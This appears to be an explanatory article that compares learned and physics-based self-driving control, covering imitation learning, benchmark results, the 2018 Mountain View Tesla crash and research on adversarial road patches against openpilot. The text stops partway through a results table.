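# Learned driving systems and physics-based control: how they fail and how each can be verified

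## Two ways to build a steering and braking loop

A car that steers and brakes itself runs a control loop, in which it senses its state, computes a command, acts, senses the result, and repeats. Engineers have two broad ways to build the part that computes the command. They can derive a physics-based controller from equations for how a car moves, which lets them analyse the controller's behaviour mathematically. Or they can train a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the network's coefficients, called weights, until its outputs match examples of good driving. Most of the differences between the two approaches appear in two tasks: staying in a lane, which is mainly steering, and keeping a safe distance from an obstacle, which is mainly braking.

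Both approaches date from the 1980s. In Munich, Ernst Dickmanns's group fitted a five-ton van, VaMoRs, with cameras and programmed its computers with equations for the road's shape and the van's motion. The software predicted the next image and used the difference between the predicted and actual images to correct its estimate of the van's position. Dickmanns and Graefe (1988), in *Dynamic monocular machine vision*, reported speeds up to 96 km/h, the van's top speed. Dickmanns (2024), in *Evolution of the "4-D Approach" to Dynamic Vision for Vehicles*, recalls two Mercedes sedans driving themselves in motorway traffic near Paris at up to 130 km/h in 1994. At Carnegie Mellon University, Pomerleau, in *ALVINN*, described a small neural network that steered a van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through campus woodland. Neural networks stayed out of commercial cars for decades,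 partly, in Dickmanns's account, because they needed so much computing power. Nvidia's PilotNet revived camera-to-steering learning in 2016. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, date the decisive shift to 2024 and 2025, with the arrival of "large driving models", networks trained on recordings from whole fleets of cars.

### Staying in a lane

The usual starting point for steering is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. Let v be the speed, L the wheelbase (the distance between front and rear wheels), δ the angle of the front wheel, θ the car's heading relative to the lane, and y its sideways position. Then

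sideways speed = v sin θ

yaw rate (how fast the heading turns) = (v/L) tan δ

Astrom and Murray (2019), in *Vehicle steering*, use this model for a running example in their control textbook. *Safety and progress proofs for a reactive planner and controller* (2021) bases a formal safety analysis on it. Li (2026), in *State-Space Modelling and Analysis*, adds an equation for the lag between a steering command and the wheels' response.

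The model gives a quick measure of how much a steering error matters. Take a straight road, with the car centred and pointing along it, and suppose the front wheels stand at a small constant error Δδ. For small angles, in radians, tan δ is close to δ and sin θ close to θ. After t seconds the heading is therefore off by vΔδt/L, and the car moves sideways at v times that, or v²Δδt/L. Adding up this sideways motion over T seconds gives

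drift = v²T²Δδ / 2L

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), an uncorrected steering error of half a degree (0.0087 radians) moves a car with a 3-metre wheelbase sideways by 900 × 0.0087 / 6, or about 1.3 metres, in one second. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so it crosses the line after roughly 0.8 seconds.

Drift grows with the square of both speed and time. At half the speed, the same error produces a quarter of the drift. Over a tenth of a second instead of a full one, it produces a hundredth, about 1.3 centimetres. A loop that measures and corrects ten times a second can therefore tolerate errors that vary from one cycle to the next. An error is dangerous when it keeps the same direction cycle after cycle because the measurements don't reveal it.

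The drift formula is an estimate, since the bicycle model holds only while the tyres do not slip sideways. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (Polack, Altché and colleagues, 2018) gives a limit for the model, based on an earlier comparison with a much more detailed simulated vehicle on curves. The model was valid while sideways acceleration stayed below 0.5μg, where μ is the friction coefficient of the road and g is gravity. The half-degree error at 30 m/s produces a sideways acceleration of about 2.6 m/s². On dry asphalt, with μ near 1, the limit is 4.9 m/s², so the estimate is usable. On a wet road with μ at 0.5, the limit drops to 2.45 m/s², which the example exceeds. For high speeds, Li switches to a model that includes tyre stiffness, the car's mass and its resistance to turning.

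### Stopping before an obstacle

A car braking at a constant deceleration b stops in v/b seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers

stopping distance = v² / 2b

With hard braking of 8 m/s², the braking distance is 56 metres from 30 m/s and 14 metres from 15 m/s. On packed snow, where the tyres might allow 3 m/s², the car needs 150 metres to stop from 30 m/s. Each second of delay before the brakes take effect adds v metres, where v is the car's speed in m/s. A full rule for following another car must also allow for that car's braking.

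Braking errors are harder to correct than steering errors. A lane-keeping loop can repeatedly detect drift and steer the car back. But if the system detects a stationary truck one second late at 30 m/s, the car has already travelled 30 metres, and no later command can recover that distance. Whether the car stops in time depends on how far away the obstacle is when the system first detects it, and the braking formula takes that distance as given.

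### How each kind of controller computes a command

A simple steering controller shows what mathematical analysis buys. For small angles the two bicycle equations combine into one: sideways acceleration equals (v²/L)δ. Write y for the car's offset from the lane centre, y′ for the rate at which the offset changes and y″ for its acceleration, and let the controller set

δ = −(L/v²)(k₁y + k₂y′)

where k₁ and k₂ are positive numbers that the engineer picks. Substituting this into the equation of motion gives y″ + k₂y′ + k₁y = 0, which is the equation of a damped spring, and every solution of it dies away to zero. So the car returns to the centre from any starting offset for which the small-angle model holds, and the engineer has established this for infinitely many starting points without driving one of them.

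The proof assumes that the lane-detection software locates the lane centre correctly. If the software places the centre half a metre too far to the left, the controller smoothly brings the car to a position half a metre left of the true centre and holds it there, even though the proof is still correct.

Real designs have more layers. In the architecture of Polack and colleagues, a planner runs ten times a second. It uses the bicycle model to predict where different sequences of acceleration and steering would take the car over the next three seconds, and picks the one with the lowest total penalty for missing the target speed, steering sharply, leaving the reference path or entering a zone drawn around each obstacle. A cap on the steering angle, tighter at higher speeds, is meant to keep the plan inside the 0.5μg region where the model can be trusted. Beneath the planner, a feedback controller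 runs a hundred times a second. It compares the car's speed and heading with the plan and corrects in proportion to the error, its rate of change and its accumulated sum. It takes no account of obstacles. The group tested the design in simulation with stationary obstacles, and gave the software their positions instead of having it detect them.

ALVINN turned raw sensor data into a direction of travel, a step that Polack and colleagues left out. Its input was 1,217 numbers: a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a laser range image of 8 by 32, and one value recording whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 45 output units, each representing a curvature between sharp left and sharp right. The van followed the curvature of the most active output unit. Pomerleau set the roughly 37,000 weights linking the units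 by training the network on 1,200 simulated road images, each labelled with the curvature that would bring the van to the road centre seven metres ahead. He used back-propagation, which works backwards from the error in the output and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it.

On new simulated images, the network came within two units of the right curvature about 90% of the time. After half an hour of training, it followed roads roughly as well as the system that Pomerleau's colleagues had built over many months with conventional image processing, although their system drove the same course twice as fast. Nobody had to specify what a road looks like. The intermediate units became filters for whole roads when all the training roads had the same width, and for a single road edge when the widths varied.

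ALVINN had no counterpart to the spring equation. Its weights determine a curvature for every possible image, but a person cannot tell from them whether the van will return to the centre of the road. Pomerleau warned that at a fork the output could swing back and forth between the two branches. He also warned that a network trained only on accurate driving would have no examples of how to get back to the road centre after a mistake, and that it would perform poorly in conditions its training had not covered. That last problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the situations a network was trained on and those in which it is used. It became more pressing as developers turned to imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce the actions an expert driver took in recorded situations. ALVINN itself soon used this approach. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks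 for Autonomous Navigation* describes versions that learned to control the van from less than five minutes of a human's driving.

Current networks often output a path for the next few seconds instead of a steering angle. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists steering and throttle commands, waypoints, and full trajectories among the outputs in use. A controller must still turn a path into wheel angles and brake pressure, so a car with a learned planner may well use feedback equations to follow the path.

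### Learned, end-to-end, camera-only

Designing a self-driving car involves three separate choices: whether a component is learned or hand-designed, whether the system is end-to-end or modular, and whether it relies on cameras alone or on several kinds of sensor. Public argument tends to treat these as one choice. The systems built by Tesla and by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, are not on opposite sides of all three, though they are usually portrayed that way.

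| System | What computes the path | Trained as one whole? | Sensors for the road ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaMoRs, 1987 | Hand-written equations | No | Cameras |
| ALVINN, late 1980s | Neural network | Yes | Camera and laser range finder |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving, version 12 onward | Neural network | Yes | Cameras |
| Waymo, 2025–26 | Neural network, with a separate checking layer | Yes | Cameras, lidar and radar |

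An end-to-end system is one that its developers train as a whole, from sensor input to planned path or control command. A modular system has separate parts for perception (finding lanes, cars and people), prediction (estimating where they will go), planning and control, with defined interfaces between them, and any of the parts may be learned. A system can be both. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and that developers can train several modules together by passing the error signal back through all of them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that is trained this way but also outputs explicit objects and road elements that other software can inspect. Guan and colleagues define "end-to-end" broadly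 enough to include such designs. Nebot and Berrio Perez use the term more narrowly when they call Tesla's version 12 the company's first true end-to-end system, because in that version a single network replaced everything between the cameras and the vehicle's controls. The objection that nobody can inspect the intermediate steps of end-to-end driving is much stronger against the narrow kind of system than against the broad kind.

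The choice of sensors is independent of the other two choices. Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses and radar does so with radio waves, while a camera-only system must infer distance from images. If low sun washes out the cameras in a camera-only car and it crashes, the crash is primarily evidence about the sensors, because the same glare would be just as dangerous with a hand-designed controller that relied on those cameras.

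Nearly every current system uses learned perception, including those whose planning and control are hand-designed. *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) describes neural networks as fairly effective at detecting and classifying objects, and nobody has an equation for what a pedestrian looks like in an image. The current dispute is therefore about what should choose the path and what should check it before the car acts. Waymo uses a learned driver and a separate onboard layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. The distinction between learned and hand-designed parts is unclear even in this design, because Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the checking layer "AI-based".

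### What testing, proof and monitoring can each show

Testing means running the system on chosen cases and recording what happens. A failed test proves that a fault exists. A pass covers that case, and supports a statistical claim about other cases only if the tests resemble the driving in question. Fremont and colleagues tested real driving software on more than 1,000 simulated variants of a pedestrian hesitating while crossing in front of a car, and found several dozen safety violations. They also ran selected variants on a test track, with a robotic dummy as the pedestrian, and recorded several unsafe runs and one collision. The car's overall behaviour on the track agreed with the simulation, but its path differed significantly, so a pass in the simulator would have been weaker evidence than a failure confirmed on the track.

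Whether a test closes the loop also matters. Open-loop evaluation scores a system's outputs on fixed recordings, while closed-loop evaluation lets each output change what the system senses next. In the half-degree example, the recorded car stays in its lane whatever the network outputs, so an open-loop test would register only a half-degree error in each frame, which looks negligible. Only a closed-loop test would show the 1.3 metres. Guan and colleagues therefore treat closeness to a recorded path as limited evidence of safe driving.

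Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every case in a defined set, given a model. The proof that a car will stop before a stationary obstacle is very short. Let d be the distance to the obstacle and v the car's speed. While the car brakes with constant deceleration b, d shrinks at v metres per second. The stopping distance v²/(2b) shrinks at the same rate, because v is falling at rate b. If d is larger than v²/(2b) when braking starts, the difference stays constant until the car stops, so the car cannot reach the obstacle. Such a condition, which stays true after every step of the loop once it is true, is called an invariant. The proof covers every speed and distance, but it assumes that the brakes deliver b and that d is the real distance. The second assumption depends on perception, where Fremont and colleagues judged in 2021 that existing proof methods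 did not scale to complex learned components.

A runtime monitor checks commands while the car drives and overrides those that break a safety condition. The braking invariant could serve as that condition. At every cycle, the monitor would compare d with v²/2b plus the distance the car will cover before the next check (3 metres at 30 m/s and ten checks a second), and apply the brakes when d no longer exceeds the total. Fremont and colleagues discuss monitors that detect when the car is about to leave its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. The car then needs a safe fallback, such as a minimal manoeuvre that protects the people in and around it, or a human who takes over. In an arrangement called Simplex, the software switches from the complicated normal controller to a safe fallback controller, so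 engineers can hope to guarantee the safety of the whole system without proving anything about the normal controller.

A monitor is useful for learned driving because it can check whether a proposed path leaves room to stop without anyone having to understand the network, whether that has 37,000 weights or billions. But the monitor needs a value for d. If that value comes from the same perception software the learned driver uses, an obstacle the software misses is missing from both, and the monitor approves the path. A stricter monitor also raises more false alarms, and at motorway speed a false alarm means braking hard in front of following traffic for no reason.

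## Steering learned from human drivers: Nvidia's PilotNet and its successors

In 2016 a group at Nvidia revived ALVINN's approach with a larger network and three days' worth of recorded driving, and tested it on public roads around Holmdel, New Jersey. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the system, which Nvidia later named PilotNet. It controlled only the steering, while the test car's adaptive cruise control handled the speed.

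### How PilotNet learned to steer

PilotNet takes one image from a camera behind the windscreen and outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. It uses 1/r rather than r because the radius is infinite on a straight road. In the bicycle model, 1/r equals tan δ / L, where δ is the steering angle and L is the wheelbase, so the output can be converted to a steering angle for a given car but does not itself depend on the wheelbase.

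The network has nine layers between image and output. The first rescales the pixel values. The next five are convolutional: each slides small filters across the image, so a filter that responds to a road edge does so wherever the edge appears. The last three combine the results into the single output. The network has about 250,000 weights, roughly seven times as many as ALVINN. Training adjusted them to minimise the average squared difference between the network's 1/r and the human driver's. The group had recorded about 72 hours of driving by March 2016, in sun, rain, snow and fog. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, sampled ten images a second, and emphasised curves so that the network would not just learn to go straight. Nobody marked lane lines or road edges in the images, yet filters in the first two layers came to pick out the outline of an unpaved road.

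Pomerleau had warned that accurate driving would contain no examples of recovery, so the group mounted two more cameras, one on each side of the central camera. The left camera's image looks like what the central camera would record if the car had drifted left. The group paired it with a command that would bring the car back within two seconds. They simulated rotations and shifts of other sizes by warping the nearest camera's image as if everything below the horizon lay on flat ground. This distorts poles, trees and other cars.

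The network learned only the corrections that its training images covered. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe an early trial in which a small wheeled robot followed a bicycle path for a few tens of metres and then wandered off. They suspected that the network could correct a sideways offset but not a wrong heading. Once they added rotated images to the training data, the robot stayed on the path.

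### What "98% autonomous" measured

Before each road test the group ran the network in a closed-loop simulator built from recorded video. The simulator used a vehicle model to work out where the network's steering would have taken the car, then warped the next frame to show the view from there. If the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator put it back and counted an intervention. The group assumed that a real takeover would last six seconds, and calculated

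autonomy = (1 − 6 × number of interventions / elapsed seconds) × 100%

Ten interventions in 600 seconds give an autonomy score of 90%. The one-metre threshold is lenient, because a car with 0.9 metres to spare on each side, as in the earlier drift example, could cross the lane line by several centimetres without the simulator counting an intervention.

In the group's road tests, the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical local drive, excluding lane changes and turns. At the assumed six seconds per takeover, that is one takeover every five minutes. The car also drove 10 miles (16 km) on the Garden State Parkway, a multi-lane highway, without a takeover. In 2020 Bojarski and colleagues reported that the early system averaged about 10 km between takeovers on that highway. If takeovers occurred at random at that rate, about one in five 16-km drives would have none.

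By mid-2020 the average distance between takeovers had risen to about 500 km of highway driving, excluding places where highways split or merge. On one trip of about 1,300 km to North Carolina and back, partly at night and in heavy rain, the car needed only one highway takeover. Changes since 2016 included the amount of data, how it was labelled, and the resolution of the distant road. The network also now output a path instead of a steering command, and a separate controller followed that path. One reason was that the same wheel angle takes a car along different paths depending on the road's surface and sideways slope, and feedback control can correct for these differences.

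An average distance is a poor predictor of how the network will drive in unfamiliar conditions. For a closed-course demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017, the group trained the network partly on recordings of the course made in rainy weather. The driving got worse when the sun came out, and the car failed to stay in its lanes when the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the course. Retraining on new recordings fixed both problems, and the car then carried hundreds of passengers.

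### Why accurate copying can still fail

If a network makes a small steering error, the car moves slightly off centre, and the next image is a little unusual for the training data. The network is less accurate on unusual images, so its next error tends to be larger, which makes the following image even more unusual. Researchers call this compounding error. It can happen even if the network predicts the driver's action almost perfectly on every recorded image, because the recordings show only the views that the human's steering produced.

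Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let a drive last T steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1, say 1 for every step spent outside the lane. Let ε be the probability that the network chooses a different action from the expert in the situations the expert gets into. Then

extra cost compared with the expert ≤ εT²

The square arises roughly as follows. The network can make its first mistake at any of T steps, with probability about ε at each. After that mistake it may be in situations it never trained on, where nothing limits its error, so it may err at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying gives T × ε × T, or εT².

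A network that makes ten decisions a second and errs once in 10,000 decisions will make 0.06 mistakes on average in a one-minute drive (T = 600). If each mistake could cause up to 600 bad steps, the bound is 36 bad steps per drive. For a two-minute drive, it is 144. But if the car always recovered within 20 steps (two seconds), the one-minute figure would be about 1.2. An open-loop test estimates the error rate ε but not the recovery time. A proof that bounds a small steering network's error on a set of images also leaves the recovery time unknown, unless it covers the car's motion too.

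The bound describes a worst case that some tasks reach, and most driving is more forgiving.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting training data in the situations that the learner itself gets into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

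1. The expert drives, and a first policy (a rule for choosing actions, such as a network) learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The learned policy drives, including into its own mistakes.
3. For every situation it reached, the expert supplies the action that they would have taken there.
4. These examples join all the earlier ones, and training produces a new policy from the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the policy that does best on validation data is the result.

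In the early rounds, the expert may make some of the decisions, because a poor first policy can spend its time in situations that a better one would never encounter.

The guarantee replaces one factor of T with a quantity u:

extra cost ≤ uTε + a constant

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. It was 20 in the example of two-second recovery. If u stays small however long the drive is, the extra cost grows in proportion to T. But if one wrong action can put the car in a ditch, u may be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. The term ε now means the average error of the best single policy, judged afterwards on the situations that the successive learners visited. A network too simple to copy the expert in all those situations will have a large ε however many rounds it trains.

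The proof also assumes that the expert can label any situation and that the training loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point). The loss is strongly convex for the linear controller in the steering experiment, but not for deep networks. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, which suggests thousands for the one-minute drive. Far fewer can be enough in practice. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer a kart in a video game, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. With ordinary copying, more laps of expert driving brought no improvement, because the laps were all alike. With DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

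On a public road, step 2 means letting an unfinished network make mistakes in traffic. As a safer substitute, PilotNet shifts images recorded while a human drives to create off-centre views, and labels each with the steering that would correct the error. But engineers must guess in advance which mistakes the network will make, as the robot on the bicycle path showed.

Later work has proved both better and worse results than the quadratic bound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the error from plain copying can grow only linearly for a deterministic expert, if training uses logarithmic loss (which penalises the network for giving the expert's action a low probability) and the network can represent the expert's policy. Steering is harder because a steering angle varies continuously and the network never matches it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer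 and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed tasks in which a smooth, deterministic imitator's error grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the controlled system damps out disturbances by itself. They also proved that plain copying avoids this if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path, which supports the idea behind the shifted cameras. Committing to several actions at a time also helped in their simulations.

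### Copying the wrong cue

A network can also predict the expert's actions well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) calls this causal misidentification. In the standard example, the camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts many frames, so in the recordings a lit light predicts very well that the driver will be braking in the next frame. A network that relies on the light scores well on recordings, but when a pedestrian steps out and nobody has braked yet, the light is off and the network does nothing. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the light and the braking. More information can therefore make an imitator worse, since without the dashboard in view the network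 would have had to rely on the image of the pedestrian.

The car's own speed can also be a misleading cue. At ten images a second, a 30-second wait at a red light produces 300 images in which the car is stationary and should stay there, and only a handful in which it pulls away. A network can learn from these images that a stationary car should remain stationary. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) found that their simulated cars sometimes stopped and never moved again, which they called the inertia problem. It became more frequent with more training data. In one test condition, with dense traffic and an unfamiliar town and weather, overall performance fell when they doubled the data from 50 to 100 hours.

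Nvidia's group ran into a related problem in 2019. PilotNet's scores in the video-based simulator kept rising while its driving on real roads became less steady. Networks trained only to stay in lane made perfect lane changes in the simulator whenever the human in the original video had changed lanes. They had learned to use the distortions left by image warping, which reveal how far the virtual car is from the recorded path. To measure the effect, Bojarski and colleagues drove the same highway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, and ran the simulator on both recordings. A network that used only the road would take the same line both times, but many of theirs moved more than half as far off centre as the human had. When they trained on hand-marked lane centres instead of the human's path, the offset fell below 5% of the human's. The simulator was closed-loop,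 so even a closed-loop test is unreliable if the simulated images contain cues that the road lacks.

De Haan and colleagues tested their remedy only in simplified synthetic settings. Researchers have since tried several others, including *GABRIL* (2025), which uses human gaze to guide training. DAgger can also help because it produces examples in which the lamp is on and the expert says to accelerate.

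### How current planners do in closed loop

Most academic tests now take place in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark, has 220 short routes, each built around a situation such as a blocked lane. Its driving score, out of 100, combines progress along the route with deductions for collisions and other infractions. Its success rate is the share of routes the car completes properly. Several models now score above 80, but usually after training on the same kinds of scenario used in the test.

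In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) measured how much of this performance remains when the scenario changes. They used 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location, traffic and goal, but one contains a standard CARLA scenario and the other an altered version. For example, an animal might replace a pedestrian, or hay bales might replace a familiar obstacle. Any difference in score within a pair is therefore due to the alteration. They tested seven learned models and one set of hand-written rules.

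| Model | Input | Bench2Drive driving score | Success on standard routes | Success on altered routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 59.9 | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 45.8 | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 77.8 | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 86.8 | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 85.1 | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 84.2 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
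| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 92.4 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | True object positions | 97.0 | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The seven learned models lost an average of 16.3% on a combined measure, the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate. Success rate alone fell by 22.8%. Both are relative drops, so a fall from 80 to 60 would count as 25%.

The size of the drop depended heavily on what had changed. Among the four strongest learned models, the combined measure fell by 7% when the car had to slow down for something that looked unfamiliar, by 34% when it had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 54% when it had to do something it had rarely seen, such as stop and wait at a fully blocked road. When a wall printed with a picture of a road blocked the way, every model drove on and scored zero, including TransFuser++, whose lidar measures the distance to the wall.

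Better perception would not prevent every failure. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of surrounding objects from the simulator, so it can't miss them. Yet its score at construction sites fell from 100 to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign in place, because it had learned to change lanes in response to the cones. TransFuser++ sometimes detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to continue at full speed.

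Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the hand-written rules in the last row of the table specifically to solve the new scenarios, partly to check that a solution existed, and gave them true object positions. The rules' success therefore shows that the altered routes were drivable, but it is little evidence of how rules would cope with scenarios their programmers had not anticipated. All the results come from a simulator and from research models, and the researchers do not claim that the figures apply to real roads.

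### Which failures better training removes

Recovery data has helped most with drift. Shifted and rotated images were enough to keep PilotNet in its lane, and simple lane-following is not the hard part of any current benchmark. Reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, addresses different mistakes. Guan and colleagues judge it most useful as an addition to imitation, for handling other traffic and recovering from the network's own errors. In principle it should also discourage stalling, since a stationary car earns no reward for progress. But as with any closed-loop training, the network learns only from what the simulator contains. If every simulated construction site has cones, the network can react to the cones alone without losing any reward.

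Stalling persists in planners trained by imitation. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix it, along with abrupt braking and paths that lead into predicted conflicts. They left the network unchanged and added a conventional optimiser after it. At each cycle, the optimiser uses a bicycle model to search near the network's path for paths that make more progress and keep further from other road users. If the network's path barely moves forward, the optimiser gives that path's shape less weight. It discards any candidate that would pass too close to another vehicle's predicted position, then chooses the best of the rest, or the centre line of the route if none remains. A speed limit based on the free distance ahead and a capped braking rule are meant to smooth the stops.

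With VAD, a planner from 2023, this raised the Bench2Drive driving score from 42 to 56 and the average share of the route completed from 56% to 72%. Collisions fell only from 117 to 97, even though VAD had plenty of room to improve, since it scores well below the strongest models in the table. The optimiser also relies on VAD's predictions of how other road users will move. Hu and colleagues considered requiring clearance from every reasonably likely movement instead of only the most likely one, but this raised the share of cases with no acceptable path from 11% to 23%.

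Learned driving models are still weakest with unfamiliar obstacles and situations. In results collected in *AUTOAGENTO* (2026), BevAD, one of the newer models, succeeds on 69% of Fail2Drive's altered routes, the highest rate among the learned models compared, but on 83% of the standard ones. *AUTOAGENTO* adds a separate detector and a runtime monitor to existing planners, which nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. In some cases where this prevented a collision, the car stopped because the system found no acceptable manoeuvre.

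## Lane-keeping misled by the road surface

PilotNet's network produced steering commands directly. In a typical commercial lane-keeping system of the same period, a trained network located the lane and conventional control software steered towards its centre. In a fatal crash in California in 2018, a lane-keeping system followed the wrong lines. Researchers have since deliberately caused similar errors with patterned patches on the road.

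### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was driving to work on US Highway 101 in Mountain View in a Tesla Model X. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance package, which combined lane-keeping (Autosteer) with cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead. A lane to the left of his split off towards an exit. The gore, a paved wedge between the two lanes, widened until it met the end of a concrete barrier. The car drove into the gore and hit the barrier's crash cushion at about 71 mph (114 km/h), and Huang died of his injuries.

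The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, reconstructed the last seconds from data stored in the car. Wagman (2020), in *Tesla crash*, reports its final findings:

| Seconds before impact | Distance left | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | | The Tesla follows another car at about 25 m, with cruise control set to 75 mph (121 km/h) |
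| 5.9 | 171 m | Autosteer begins steering left, towards the gore |
| about 5 | | Autosteer loses the lane lines and starts following lines that lead into the gore |
| 3.9 | 114 m | Cruise control no longer detects a car ahead and accelerates from 62 mph (100 km/h) |
| about 3.5 | | Autosteer detects a right-hand line with high confidence; the car is near the middle of the gore |
| 0 | 0 m | Impact at 70.8 mph (114 km/h) |

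The steering began about a second before Autosteer lost the lines, and NTSB staff could not say exactly why. They suspected a combination of faded lines, bright sun and the car in front. In 4brad's *NTSB report on Tesla Autopilot Silicon Valley Fatality is out*, Brad Templeton, who often drives that stretch, infers that the line on the left of Huang's lane was too worn to detect. Autosteer probably mistook the next line over, the far edge of the gore, for the lane's left boundary. When the near edge became clearer, it probably took that as the right boundary and so mistook the gore for a lane.

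The same mistake made the Tesla accelerate. Once it had left its lane, the slower car was no longer in front of it, so the cruise control sped up towards the 75 mph that Huang had set. Neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking responded. The Tesla had 114 metres left when it began to accelerate, and hard braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped it from 62 mph in about 48 metres. But according to 4brad's *NTSB comes down hard on Tesla, Driver Monitoring, AEB*, the NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to detect a barrier like this one.

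Huang did not brake or steer either. The NTSB's *HWY18FH011 Preliminary* (2018) records that the car detected his hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds, but not in the last six. Templeton points out that the sensor measures turning force, so it cannot distinguish a light grip from no grip. Huang's phone had a game open. He also had reason to be wary of this exit. Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that Autopilot had steered towards the same spot days earlier, that Huang had corrected it, and that he had told relatives it had happened before. Tesla said the crash could have happened only if he was not watching the road.

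The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives the probable cause as Autopilot steering into the gore because of its limitations, together with Huang's failure to respond. It attributes that failure to distraction, probably by the game, and to overreliance on Autopilot. It also says that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of driver engagement contributed to the crash. An earlier crash had crushed the cushion in front of the barrier, and the state's failure to repair it promptly made Huang's injuries worse.

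### What was learned and what was hand-designed

The version of Autopilot in Huang's car was a modular system with learned perception. In a talk covered by CleanTechnica's *Tesla Director Of AI Discusses Programming A Neural Net For Autopilot (Video)* (2018), Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, described a vision network trained on labelled images. The talk's abstract, in Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, describes code still in transition from hand-written to trained. Neither account specifies how the release in the crash computed steering and speed, but the NTSB's timeline treats Autosteer, cruise control and emergency braking as separate functions, and speeding up to a set speed when the road ahead is clear is an ordinary cruise-control rule. Version 12 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's first true end-to-end system, came years later.

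The crash is therefore evidence about learned lane detection and about a braking system that did not respond to a large fixed object, but it provides little evidence about end-to-end driving. Wagman lists several changes that Tesla later made. An updated vision system was meant to recognise faded markings better. Autopilot began to warn drivers sooner if it detected neither a valid lane line nor hands on the wheel. A new function estimated where the drivable space ahead ended and braked hard as the car approached that point, even if the type of object there was unknown. It gave at most 2.5 seconds' warning, and Tesla intended it mainly to alert the driver and soften the impact at highway speeds.

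### Road patches and openpilot

Worn paint misled Autosteer by accident. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) studied whether someone could deliberately mislead a lane-keeping system on a road with intact lane lines. They used openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from Comma.ai that owners can install in many ordinary cars.

In the assumed scenario, the attacker knows the software in full, has recorded camera images on the target road, and can lay a patch there that looks like a dirty road repair. The real lane lines stay visible. The victim drives at the speed limit with no car close ahead, watches the road and is ready to take over. An optimisation program chose the patch's grey markings so that the network would detect a lane bending to one side.

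The main test used 40 ten-second clips of real driving, half on highways and half on local roads. The group tried to push the car left and right in separate runs of each clip, for a total of 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the car moved far enough to touch the lane line (0.735 metres on a highway, 0.285 metres on a local road) within 2.5 seconds, a figure commonly used for drivers' average reaction time. Between 97.5% and 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on how conspicuous the patch was, and they took about 0.9 seconds on average.

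Three further experiments tested different parts of the chain from patch to collision:

| Experiment | What the camera recorded | What moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
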